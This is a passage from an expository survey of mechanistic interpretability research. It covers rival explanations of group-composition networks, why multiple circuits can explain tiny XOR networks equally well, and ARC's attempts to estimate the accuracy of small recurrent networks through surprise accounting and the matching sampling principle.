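| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

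Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value test especially telling because it reduced the error, which Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm didn't predict. But in Wu and colleagues' circuit, as in the main part of Yip and colleagues' integral, the x/2 part of each ReLU cancels out and only |x|/2 contributes. Using the absolute value therefore doubles every score, which makes a correct network more confident. Passing these tests is weak evidence for the coset explanation because networks that work in other ways pass too, although failing one would have counted heavily against it.

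### Replies and extensions

Later researchers still disagree about how much cosets matter. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks that do modular addition to use exact cosets when the modulus has factors, but often only one of a network's frequencies matched an exact coset. So they call the set of numbers that a neuron picks out an "approximate coset", and argue that this idea unifies the explanations for modular addition and permutations. The idea describes what the neurons respond to, but it would need more detail to support a proof.

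A LessWrong post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compared the two older explanations using two groups of 104 actions whose representations have the same traces. It found that a network's activity contained no information about cosets beyond what its representations already provided. This evidence is weak because it comes from a self-described first project in the field and measures only what a simple classifier can extract. The result is also expected under Wu and colleagues' explanation, because there the cosets and the representation are two aspects of the same vectors.

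In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for every finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. They also prove that the neuron's three lists come to depend on rank-one matrices, each proportional to a product of the other two, a pattern Wu and colleagues had observed in the five-object networks. The proof applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on all input pairs. It doesn't show that the vectors belong to a finite set that the group permutes, so it explains Chughtai and colleagues' observation but not the cosets.

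The mathematics also extends to some operations that don't form a group. Multiplication modulo 6 doesn't form one because nothing undoes multiplying by 0, but 1 and 5 form a group, and so do 2 and 4. In the second group, 4 acts as 1 normally does, since 4 × 2 = 8, which wraps around to 2. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication appears to use separate representations for such subsets, and that these representations explain a substantial part of its scores. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies an infinite group, where checking every input is impossible.

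Researchers still can't generally predict which representations a network will learn. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks whose weights start close to zero learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded as numbers. For networks trained in the usual way, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the learned representations vary between random seeds and that researchers discover them only after training. A verifier like Wu and colleagues' therefore needs a new hint for each network.

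## Tiny logic networks with many valid explanations

The rival explanations of the permutation networks turned out to describe the same vectors, but explanations of one network can't always be reconciled this way. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny MLPs on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every candidate explanation of a trained network, and many passed, including some that contradicted one another.

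Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data they could collect. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, with only one explanation of a network with fixed weights meeting a fixed set of criteria.

Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways. In the "where-then-what" strategy, they find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out which logic gate, such as AND or OR, each part carries out. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start from an algorithm and search the network for parts that match its steps. The first strategy found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. The second found several algorithms that matched the same network, and several places in the network that matched a single algorithm. The problem persisted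 with larger networks, longer training, added noise and training on several tasks at once.

### An XOR network with two circuits

A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show how this happens:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

The answer is "yes" if the output is above 0.75.

| a | b | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | Output | Answer |
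|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The first pair of neurons computes XOR as "a and not b, or b and not a". The second pair computes it as "a or b, but not both". With either pair set to zero, the other still gives the right answer on all four inputs. The two circuits pass the same test, although they share no neurons and use different algorithms.

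Of the 16 subsets of the hidden neurons, six give the right answers when the other neurons are set to zero: the two pairs, three of the four triples and the whole network. The triple h₁, h₂, h₃ fails, so adding a neuron to a working circuit can break it.

Even a single circuit has more than one interpretation. Since h₁ and h₂ are never both on, the step that combines them can be read as either OR or XOR. An interpretation can also treat "off" as true for h₁, h₂, both or neither, which makes eight interpretations in total.

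### Ablation

Replacing the neurons outside a circuit with zeros can give a different result from replacing them with their averages. The triple h₁, h₂, h₄ passes with zeros but fails with averages. The average of h₃ is 1, so when both inputs are 0, the output becomes 1 and the answer changes to "yes". Six circuits pass with zeros and five with averages.

The same disagreement occurs in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly changed between questions. The model relied on these values, but there was no evidence that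 they carried information about any particular capital.

Ablation can also miss backups. Removing h₁ and h₂ from the XOR network changes none of its answers, so they look unimportant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how corrupting components during a normal run finds every part of a circuit that needs all its parts, but misses parallel backups. Restoring components during a corrupted run finds these backups, but misses parts that only work together.

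### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others introduced in 2022, tests what information each part of a network carries. It replaces each part's value with its value on another input that is equivalent according to the explanation. Parts that supposedly don't matter get their values from random inputs. If the network gets worse, the explanation has left something out.

Suppose an explanation of the XOR network attributes the output entirely to h₁ and h₂. Scrubbing then replaces the values of h₃ and h₄ with their values on a random input, which adds 1 to the output half the time. When the right answer is "no", this produces a wrong "yes" half the time, so accuracy falls to 75%. Ablation didn't reveal the problem because setting h₃ and h₄ to zero happens not to reduce accuracy.

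The explanations "each pair computes XOR" and "the hidden layer as a whole computes XOR" both pass scrubbing, even though the second explains almost nothing about how the network works. So scrubbing doesn't determine how detailed an explanation should be.

The test also can't identify the last step. Under the first of these explanations, scrubbing only swaps values between inputs with the same XOR, so the two pairs always agree. The test would give the same result whether the network combines them with OR or AND, or uses only one of them.

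### Alignment with a causal model

Researchers can settle the last step by making the two pairs disagree. They write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines an alignment as a choice of neurons for each variable and a function that converts those neurons' values into the variable's value.

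The test, called an interchange intervention, runs the network on one input but replaces the aligned neurons' values with those from a run on another input. It makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of this kind.

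In the XOR network, we can give the first pair the values it has on the input (1, 0) and the second pair the values it has on (0, 0). The network then outputs 1, which is consistent with OR but not AND. The algorithm "compute XOR twice, then combine the results with OR" matches the network's output after every such swap.

Neither of the two small circuits explains the whole network. For example, we can align "a and not b" with h₁ and "b and not a" with h₂, run the network on the input 1, 0, and replace h₁ with its value on the input 0, 0. Both variables are then false, so the algorithm outputs "no", but the network still outputs "yes" because of the second pair.

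Some ambiguity remains even here. An algorithm that treats h₁ and h₂ as separate variables also passes every swap. "Compute XOR twice" can be mapped onto the network in two ways, since either pair can be the first copy. These differences are harmless because they concern only the level of detail and the labels. However, Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations that passed this test in their trained networks.

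### Alignments that fit any algorithm

The test becomes useless if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it.

The main assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. For example, the four inputs of the XOR network produce four different lists of values for h₁ to h₄. A complicated enough map can identify the input from the hidden state and give the algorithm's variables the right values for that input. After a swap, it can supply a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that is supposed to happen in the network.

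Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by also covering networks that could not do the task. In this task, a model has to predict "Mary" as the person John gives something to. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only for a fully trained model.

Allowing only linear maps prevents these trivial matches, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and some evidence suggests that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A score from a network with random weights at least provides a baseline.

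### Stricter criteria

One way to reduce the number of explanations is to accept only the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that "smallest" can mean several things. In its example, six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The network combines all six with XOR, so everything cancels except x₂.

Of the 64 subsets of these components, 16 match the network on every input. A common search method removes one component at a time until removing any single remaining component would break the circuit. Here it removes only the component that computes 0 and stops with the other five, although removing both copies of x₁ together would leave a working circuit. Five of the 16 working circuits contain no smaller working circuit, and only one of these, the x₂ component alone, has the fewest components.

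In the XOR network, the two pairs are tied for smallest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that shares some authors with the XOR study, gives an even simpler example. A network copies its input to A and to B, and outputs "yes" if either is on. A and B each pass the ablation test alone. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so a preference for simplicity can't favour either one. But if someone forces A on while the input is 0, the network outputs "yes" and the circuit containing only B outputs "no". Once the criteria include such interventions, only the circuit with both A and B passes. In larger networks, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

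A lower error tolerance can also make a circuit unique. In the XOR network, only the complete set of neurons always gives an output less than 1 away from the original. With a tolerance of exactly 1, five circuits qualify. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulation constrained by a map of the connections between real neurons. Its search found one smallest circuit within a tolerance of 0.05, and at least three of about the same size at 0.10.

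There may also be no circuit that fully passes stricter tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits preserve the behaviour, contain all of it, and have no unnecessary parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

### Comparing sets of implementations

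Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an explanation, rather than choosing a single explanation. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For approximate equivalence, they measure how far each implementation of one explanation is from the nearest implementation of the other, and take the largest distance.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the method generates a sample. It changes parts of a network that lie outside its circuit, which should produce variants that work the same way. It then checks how often two variants of one network have more similar internal representations than variants of different networks. If both networks work the same way, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score of about 1. The score is 0.4 if it happens 80% of the time and 0 if it always happens.

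The researchers first tried this on their 600 transformers that check for repeated numbers, where they knew the right answer. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Comparisons between different versions of the sorting method averaged 0.43, and comparisons between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. So the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

They then used the John and Mary task to compare GPT-2 and Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights matched one with 160 million, so researchers might be able to learn about the large model by studying the small one. However, two Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

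Testing whether networks are equivalent can be easier than testing whether one explanation is correct, but the method still depends on knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. In the XOR network, someone could choose either pair as the circuit and would then create variants by changing the other pair.

### When circuits are unique

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* examines how architecture, training and task complexity affect the number of equivalent circuits in small MLPs trained on logic tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity, for example by pushing weights towards zero, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, while task complexity was a strong predictor of it. On simpler tasks, networks came to rely on one causal pathway, but a growing number of redundant circuits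 contained it.

The effect of size is a problem for explanations of large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that under mild assumptions, a network has several circuits that overlap little but reproduce the same behaviour about equally well. The argument relies on the number of possible circuits. For example, forty connections have about a trillion subsets. If each subset's effect on the output were a single number, and we sorted the subsets by that number into a million narrow bands, the average band would contain about a million subsets. Subsets in the same band have nearly the same effect, and small differences don't matter when the right answer scores well above the alternatives. In experiments on language models, the paper even found a circuit of three connections in which no single connection was indispensable.

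That proof shows that alternatives exist but doesn't establish how often researchers encounter them. Yavuz measured this for groups of 12 neurons by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. Yavuz started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as one that requires identifying Simba and then Scar. Setting 12 selected neurons to the values they had when the model was given only the first step made it prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. The effect rarely required all 12 selected neurons. In the *Lion King* example, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

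In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases in which the model was less confident in its original answer, but only 4 of the 13 in which it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs another test. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, and the rest of the model may contain more alternatives.

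### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a network, but they consider non-uniqueness a problem when the aim is understanding. Some sciences have several valid theories of the same thing, and interpretability may be like this too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this pragmatic view. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a chosen set of questions about a network. Whether the explanation is unique depends on those questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that give correct answers to all of them. If several remain,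 the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

Someone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm can accept most of this, but they would still need evidence that rules out the other algorithms. An explanation is identifiable if such evidence exists. For someone who only wants to control a network, two explanations that recommend the same change are equally useful. The disagreement matters in practice when the explanations recommend different changes.

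### Two explanations, two valid bounds

A proof of accuracy doesn't require a unique explanation. For the XOR network, one proof could use the first pair of neurons and another could use the second. Each would cover the worst case for the other pair, using only the fact that it adds between 0 and 1 to the output.

When exactly one input is 1, the explained pair contributes 1. The output is then at least 1, which proves that the network correctly returns "yes". When the inputs are equal, the explained pair contributes 0, but the other pair might add 1 and cause a wrong "yes". Both proofs therefore guarantee only 50% accuracy, which is a valid but weak bound because the true accuracy is 100%. A proof that uses both pairs guarantees 100%.

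Both pairs passed the ablation test perfectly, but neither led to a tight bound. For verification, how much an explanation leaves out matters more than whether other explanations are also valid.

The choice between explanations matters for predicting what a network will do on untested inputs. At a = b = 0.5, the first pair gives 0 ("no") and the second gives 1 ("yes"). The network outputs "yes", so the second pair is right. At a = 2 and b = 0, the first pair gives 2 and the second gives 0. The network again outputs "yes", but this time the first pair is right. Neither disagreement appears on the four original inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) similarly found that, in practice, reasonable changes to the analysis led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

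Hadad and colleagues address this by proving that a circuit matches its network throughout a continuous range of inputs. They feed the same input to the circuit and the network, and use a verification tool to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They can also let the omitted components take any value that inputs in a given range could produce, instead of fixing them at zero or an average. In their experiments on image models, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

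For the XOR network, a check over all inputs between 0 and 1 would reject both pairs. At a = 0.7 and b = 0, each pair gives 0.7, which means "no", while the network's output is 1.4, which means "yes".

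## Explaining recurrent networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The XOR network has only four hidden neurons, so anyone can test every candidate circuit in it. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of slightly larger trained networks, as test cases for full explanations. The networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and belong to four families, each trained on a different simple task. The researchers think they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights, but they could not fully explain one with 432 weights despite putting a lot of work into it.

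ARC argues that interpretability researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily do the same tasks as these small recurrent networks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain a network with a few hundred weights.

### Reading one number at a time

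The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 6, 9, 4, the answer is the first position. They are recurrent networks, which read the sequence one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The hidden neurons' values h all start at zero, and each new number x updates them:

new h = ReLU(W_hh × old h + W_hi × x)

After the last number, the network multiplies h by a third matrix, W_oh, to get a score for each position. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

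With d hidden neurons and n numbers in the sequence, W_hi has d weights, W_hh has d² and W_oh has n × d.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

The accuracies are for random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

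### Six pieces from ten weights

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

ARC's first step is to rescale the two neurons, a and b, so that their input weights are exactly 1 and −1. As in other ReLU networks, this doesn't change the output. After the first number, neuron a holds ReLU(x₀) and neuron b holds ReLU(−x₀), so at most one of them is on. After the second number, they hold

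a = ReLU(x₁ − p × old a + q × old b)

b = ReLU(−x₁ + r × old a − s × old b)

and Δ = v × b − u × a. All six letters stand for positive numbers. In the trained network, p and s are at most 1, while q and r are at least 1.

If x₀ is positive, neuron a ends up on when x₁ is above p × x₀, and neuron b when x₁ is below r × x₀. This gives three linear pieces, and negative values of x₀ give three more. On every piece, Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive coefficients a₀ and a₁:

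| x₀ | x₁ | Neurons on at the end | a₀ | a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below p × x₀ | b | vr | v |
| Positive | Between p × x₀ and r × x₀ | Both | up + vr | u + v |
| Positive | Above r × x₀ | a | up | u |
| Negative | Below q × x₀ | b | vs | v |
| Negative | Between q × x₀ and s × x₀ | Both | uq + vs | u + v |
| Negative | Above s × x₀ | a | uq | u |

When only b is on, Δ is positive, and the table shows that this happens only if x₀ is the larger number. When only a is on, Δ is negative and x₁ is the larger number. So the network is always right on these four pieces.

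The network can make mistakes only on the two pieces where both neurons are on, because these contain the line x₀ = x₁. It would make no mistakes there if a₀ and a₁ were equal. Training made them equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. If a₀ were 1.0005 and a₁ were 1, for example, the inputs 1 and 1.0002 would give Δ = 0.0003, and the network would wrongly treat 1 as the larger number.

The error rate follows from the angle between two lines. On a graph of x₁ against x₀, the correct boundary has a slope of 1, and the network's boundary has a slope that differs from this by 1/2,048. The angle between them is half of that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. Each of the two pieces contains one such wedge of wrong answers, so the wedges cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. The random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is

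1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to give an equally precise figure.

The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand. If p, q, r and s are all 1, the neurons' final values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the network is right whenever the two numbers differ.

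### Surprise accounting

An estimate can be accurate without explaining much, since someone could get it by checking every case. The Alignment Research Center measures how much an explanation explains with a method called surprise accounting, which counts surprise in bits. An event with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10.

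total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts everything in it that works out for no apparent reason. This surprise corresponds roughly to the length of a proof, and the remaining surprise corresponds to how loose the proved bound is. The two kinds of surprise can be added because they have the same unit, unlike length and looseness.

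The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight inputs and always outputs "true". Each half of the circuit has seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines the two halves. Without any explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs has a 50% chance of giving "true", so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
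|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half is also an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

It takes 1 bit to notice the OR gate, and this raises the chance of "true" on each input to 75%. The pattern of NOT gates alone hardly improves the total. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half is the opposite of the other, and "A or not A" is always true.

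A better explanation probably doesn't exist, because the circuit's designer chose one half at random and made the other half its opposite. More generally, ARC calls an explanation a "full understanding" if its total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. If only one in 2⁴⁰ random weight settings performed as well as a trained network, for instance, finding one would take about 40 bits of optimization.

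By this standard, a lookup table can be a full explanation if nothing shorter exists. There is likely no shorter explanation of how Zhang and colleagues' image classifier reproduces 50,000 random labels.

### Forty bits for ten weights

For the network with ten weights, ARC counts the following:

| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the neurons, which works for any weights | 0 |
| Checking the signs of all ten weights | 10 |
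| Checking whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Checking which coefficient is larger on the four pieces with one neuron on | 4 |
| Checking that a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2¹¹ on the other two pieces | 22 |
| Remaining surprise, since the estimate is almost exact | about 0 |

The total is about 40 bits. It is arguably 36, because the ratio of the two coefficients on each of the four pieces is p, q, r or s, so the earlier checks already determine which coefficient is larger.

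ARC has not measured how much optimization went into the network, but considers 40 bits a plausible match for it, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits each. So "full understanding" has a precise definition, but nobody has established the exact threshold, even for ten weights.

### Three numbers and 32 weights

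Checking one piece at a time soon becomes impractical. In the smallest network, the first number creates two pieces and the second divides each into three. If every further number divided each piece into three, a sequence of ten would produce 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 pieces, and a network with 16 neurons can produce many more. The 432 weights take 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation with even one bit of surprise per piece would be far too long to count as full understanding. Such an explanation would also take more computation than sampling at any reasonable budget.

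ARC no longer considers a pure piece-by-piece explanation adequate for the network with 32 weights. It used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In the smallest network, for example, if p equalled s, q equalled r and u equalled v, reversing the signs of x₀ and x₁ would swap the two neurons and reverse the sign of Δ. Only three of the six pieces, those with positive x₀, would then need checking. These equalities hold only roughly in a trained network, so relying on them makes the estimate less accurate.

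For the 32-weight network, the researchers estimated the accuracy in two ways, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks this is more or less a full understanding, but is less sure than for the ten-weight network. The analysis also led to an improved, hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

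### Maxima that leave one number out

For the network with 432 weights, ARC's researchers looked for neurons with a recognizable job. After rescaling, they found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Their updates are approximately

new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Together, these neurons keep track of the largest number so far. The sum n₂ + n₄ is the running maximum, n₂ is the maximum before the latest number, and n₄ is how much the latest number raised it. Neurons 6 and 7 use these values:

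new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

For the sequence 6, 9, 4, the four neurons take the following values:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

At the end, n₇ is the maximum minus the latest number, 9 − 4 = 5. Neuron 6 computes the same thing but leaves out the number just before the latest one, so it holds 6 − 4 = 2. The two values differ by 3 because leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 6, so 9 is the largest number and 6 is the second-largest. Neuron 1 combines the other four to leave out the number two places before the latest.

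These leave-one-out maxima help with the task but don't solve it alone. The sequences 6, 9, 4 and 4, 9, 6 have the same three leave-one-out maxima, but the second-largest number is first in one and last in the other.

ARC extended the pattern by hand into a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. The remaining errors may come largely from the running maximum, which starts at zero and so ignores negative numbers. In about 1.1% of sequences, at most one of the ten numbers is positive, so the second-largest is negative.

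The hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, so it can't match the trained network's 16 neurons one to one. ARC found no hand-built counterpart for most of the trained neurons. Eleven of the 16 remain unexplained, and most of those have many strong connections instead of a few. The formulas for the other five are approximations whose errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. Nobody has calculated how these errors affect the answer, so the explanation doesn't give an estimate close to the real accuracy of 95.3%.

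### The matching sampling principle

Because full understanding is a demanding standard, ARC mostly uses a more practical one. It compares a mechanistic estimate with a sampling estimate that uses the same amount of computation.

Each run of the largest network is either right or wrong, with a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. Estimating the network's accuracy from 10,000 runs therefore gives a typical error of √(0.045 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation should be at least this close. One that uses as much computation as 100 runs may be off by about 2 points.

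ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G that can match sampling for any weights, if G is given a suitable explanation of those weights. The explanation can be at most about as long as the weights. With a budget of 1/ε² runs of the network, G's squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of sampling with the same budget. G must also be mechanistic.

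ARC limits the explanation's length partly because it wants to learn the explanation during training, using about as much compute as learning the weights. It also considers this length sufficient, because it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its own description.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition as a condition on G, but ARC gives an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation links those 100 outputs to the rest. If the output is always 1, the conjecture implies that there is a short explanation of why, and G can return 1 only with that explanation.

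The argument for the conjecture is that a large departure from what a simple estimate predicts must have a cause. For example, a network with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs instead of the expected 50%. With so many inputs, this gap is very unlikely to arise by chance. One possible cause is that only ten bits matter, and the network happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then specifies the ten bits, and G runs the network once for each combination. If G is limited to 512 runs, it assumes that half of the remaining combinations give 1. It then does only slightly better than sampling, which is why the conjecture is only that G can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

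### Why the explanation can't simply state the answer

This version of the principle has a loophole. The explanation could just be the sentence "the accuracy is 95.3%", and G could copy the figure.

To prevent this, ARC splits the network's input into two parts, a context c and a remainder x. G has to estimate the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c, using the same explanation for every c. For the ten-number network, c could be the first five numbers and x the last five. G would then have to estimate how often the network is right on sequences that begin with, say, 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 2.0. There are too many possible beginnings for a short explanation to list the answers, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them.

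G's error only has to be small on average over random contexts. Requiring it to be small for every context would be too strict, because a context could itself contain a complicated program that the explanation doesn't describe.

The principle is only that an explanation exists, so it could be true even if nobody can find the explanation. ARC therefore also proposes a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm follows the training and builds the explanation as the weights change. This algorithm is allowed only about as much time as the training takes.

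ARC expects that such explanations could be as long and incomprehensible as the network, and wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to use them. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability".

### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network at least as efficiently as sampling. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, entrants should add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, estimate the accuracy of many noisy copies, and average the squared errors. A better test, which takes more resources, is to use networks trained with different seeds. The collection includes five more networks with the same architecture for this purpose.

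Nobody appears to have met the challenge by early December 2026. The most detailed public attempts are in the comments on ARC's *AlgZoo*. One reader modelled neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The model explained 99.2% of the variation in these neurons' effect on the next step, though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

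Another reader, Martin Keane, studied the whole network. Replacing every number in the input sequence except the two largest with zero raised its accuracy to 100%, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Removing almost any part of the network sharply reduced its accuracy. Keane also found that the hidden values move along a spiral as the network processes the sequence, so their position can indicate how long ago a number appeared. A smaller adjustment distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after.

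Another commenter asked whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step. Once these are known, the ReLUs no longer matter and the remaining steps merge into a single matrix. But the matrix depends on the positions of the two largest numbers, so ten positions give 90 matrices. The published analysis describes the properties of these matrices but doesn't calculate how often they lead to the right answer. That calculation would also have to include the other eight numbers, which seem to cause the errors.

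ARC expects that a solution will have to combine features like the leave-one-out maxima with the symmetry-based checks that worked for the smaller networks, and that an algorithm will have to carry out most of the analysis. It would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, for which it already has efficient algorithms, because recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, which can produce complicated structure by chance.

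An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the group did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher added that good examples on simple models would be a major success and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

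## Estimating the average output of random networks from their weights

ARC has had more success with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training, even though these networks are much larger than the recurrent one with 432 weights. A random network does nothing useful, but ARC's researchers can estimate its average output accurately without running it.

The results are estimates rather than guarantees, so they only have to be close for typical random weights, where most of the errors cancel. The bounds for the largest-number networks had to allow for errors that all point in the same direction.

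### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study a rule for making such estimates: treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a reason to do otherwise. For example, a logic circuit might compute

(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)

For random bits, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If the brackets were independent, both would be true 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But x₂ appears in both, so when the first bracket is true, the second is true whenever x₃ is, which is half the time. The corrected estimate is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exact.

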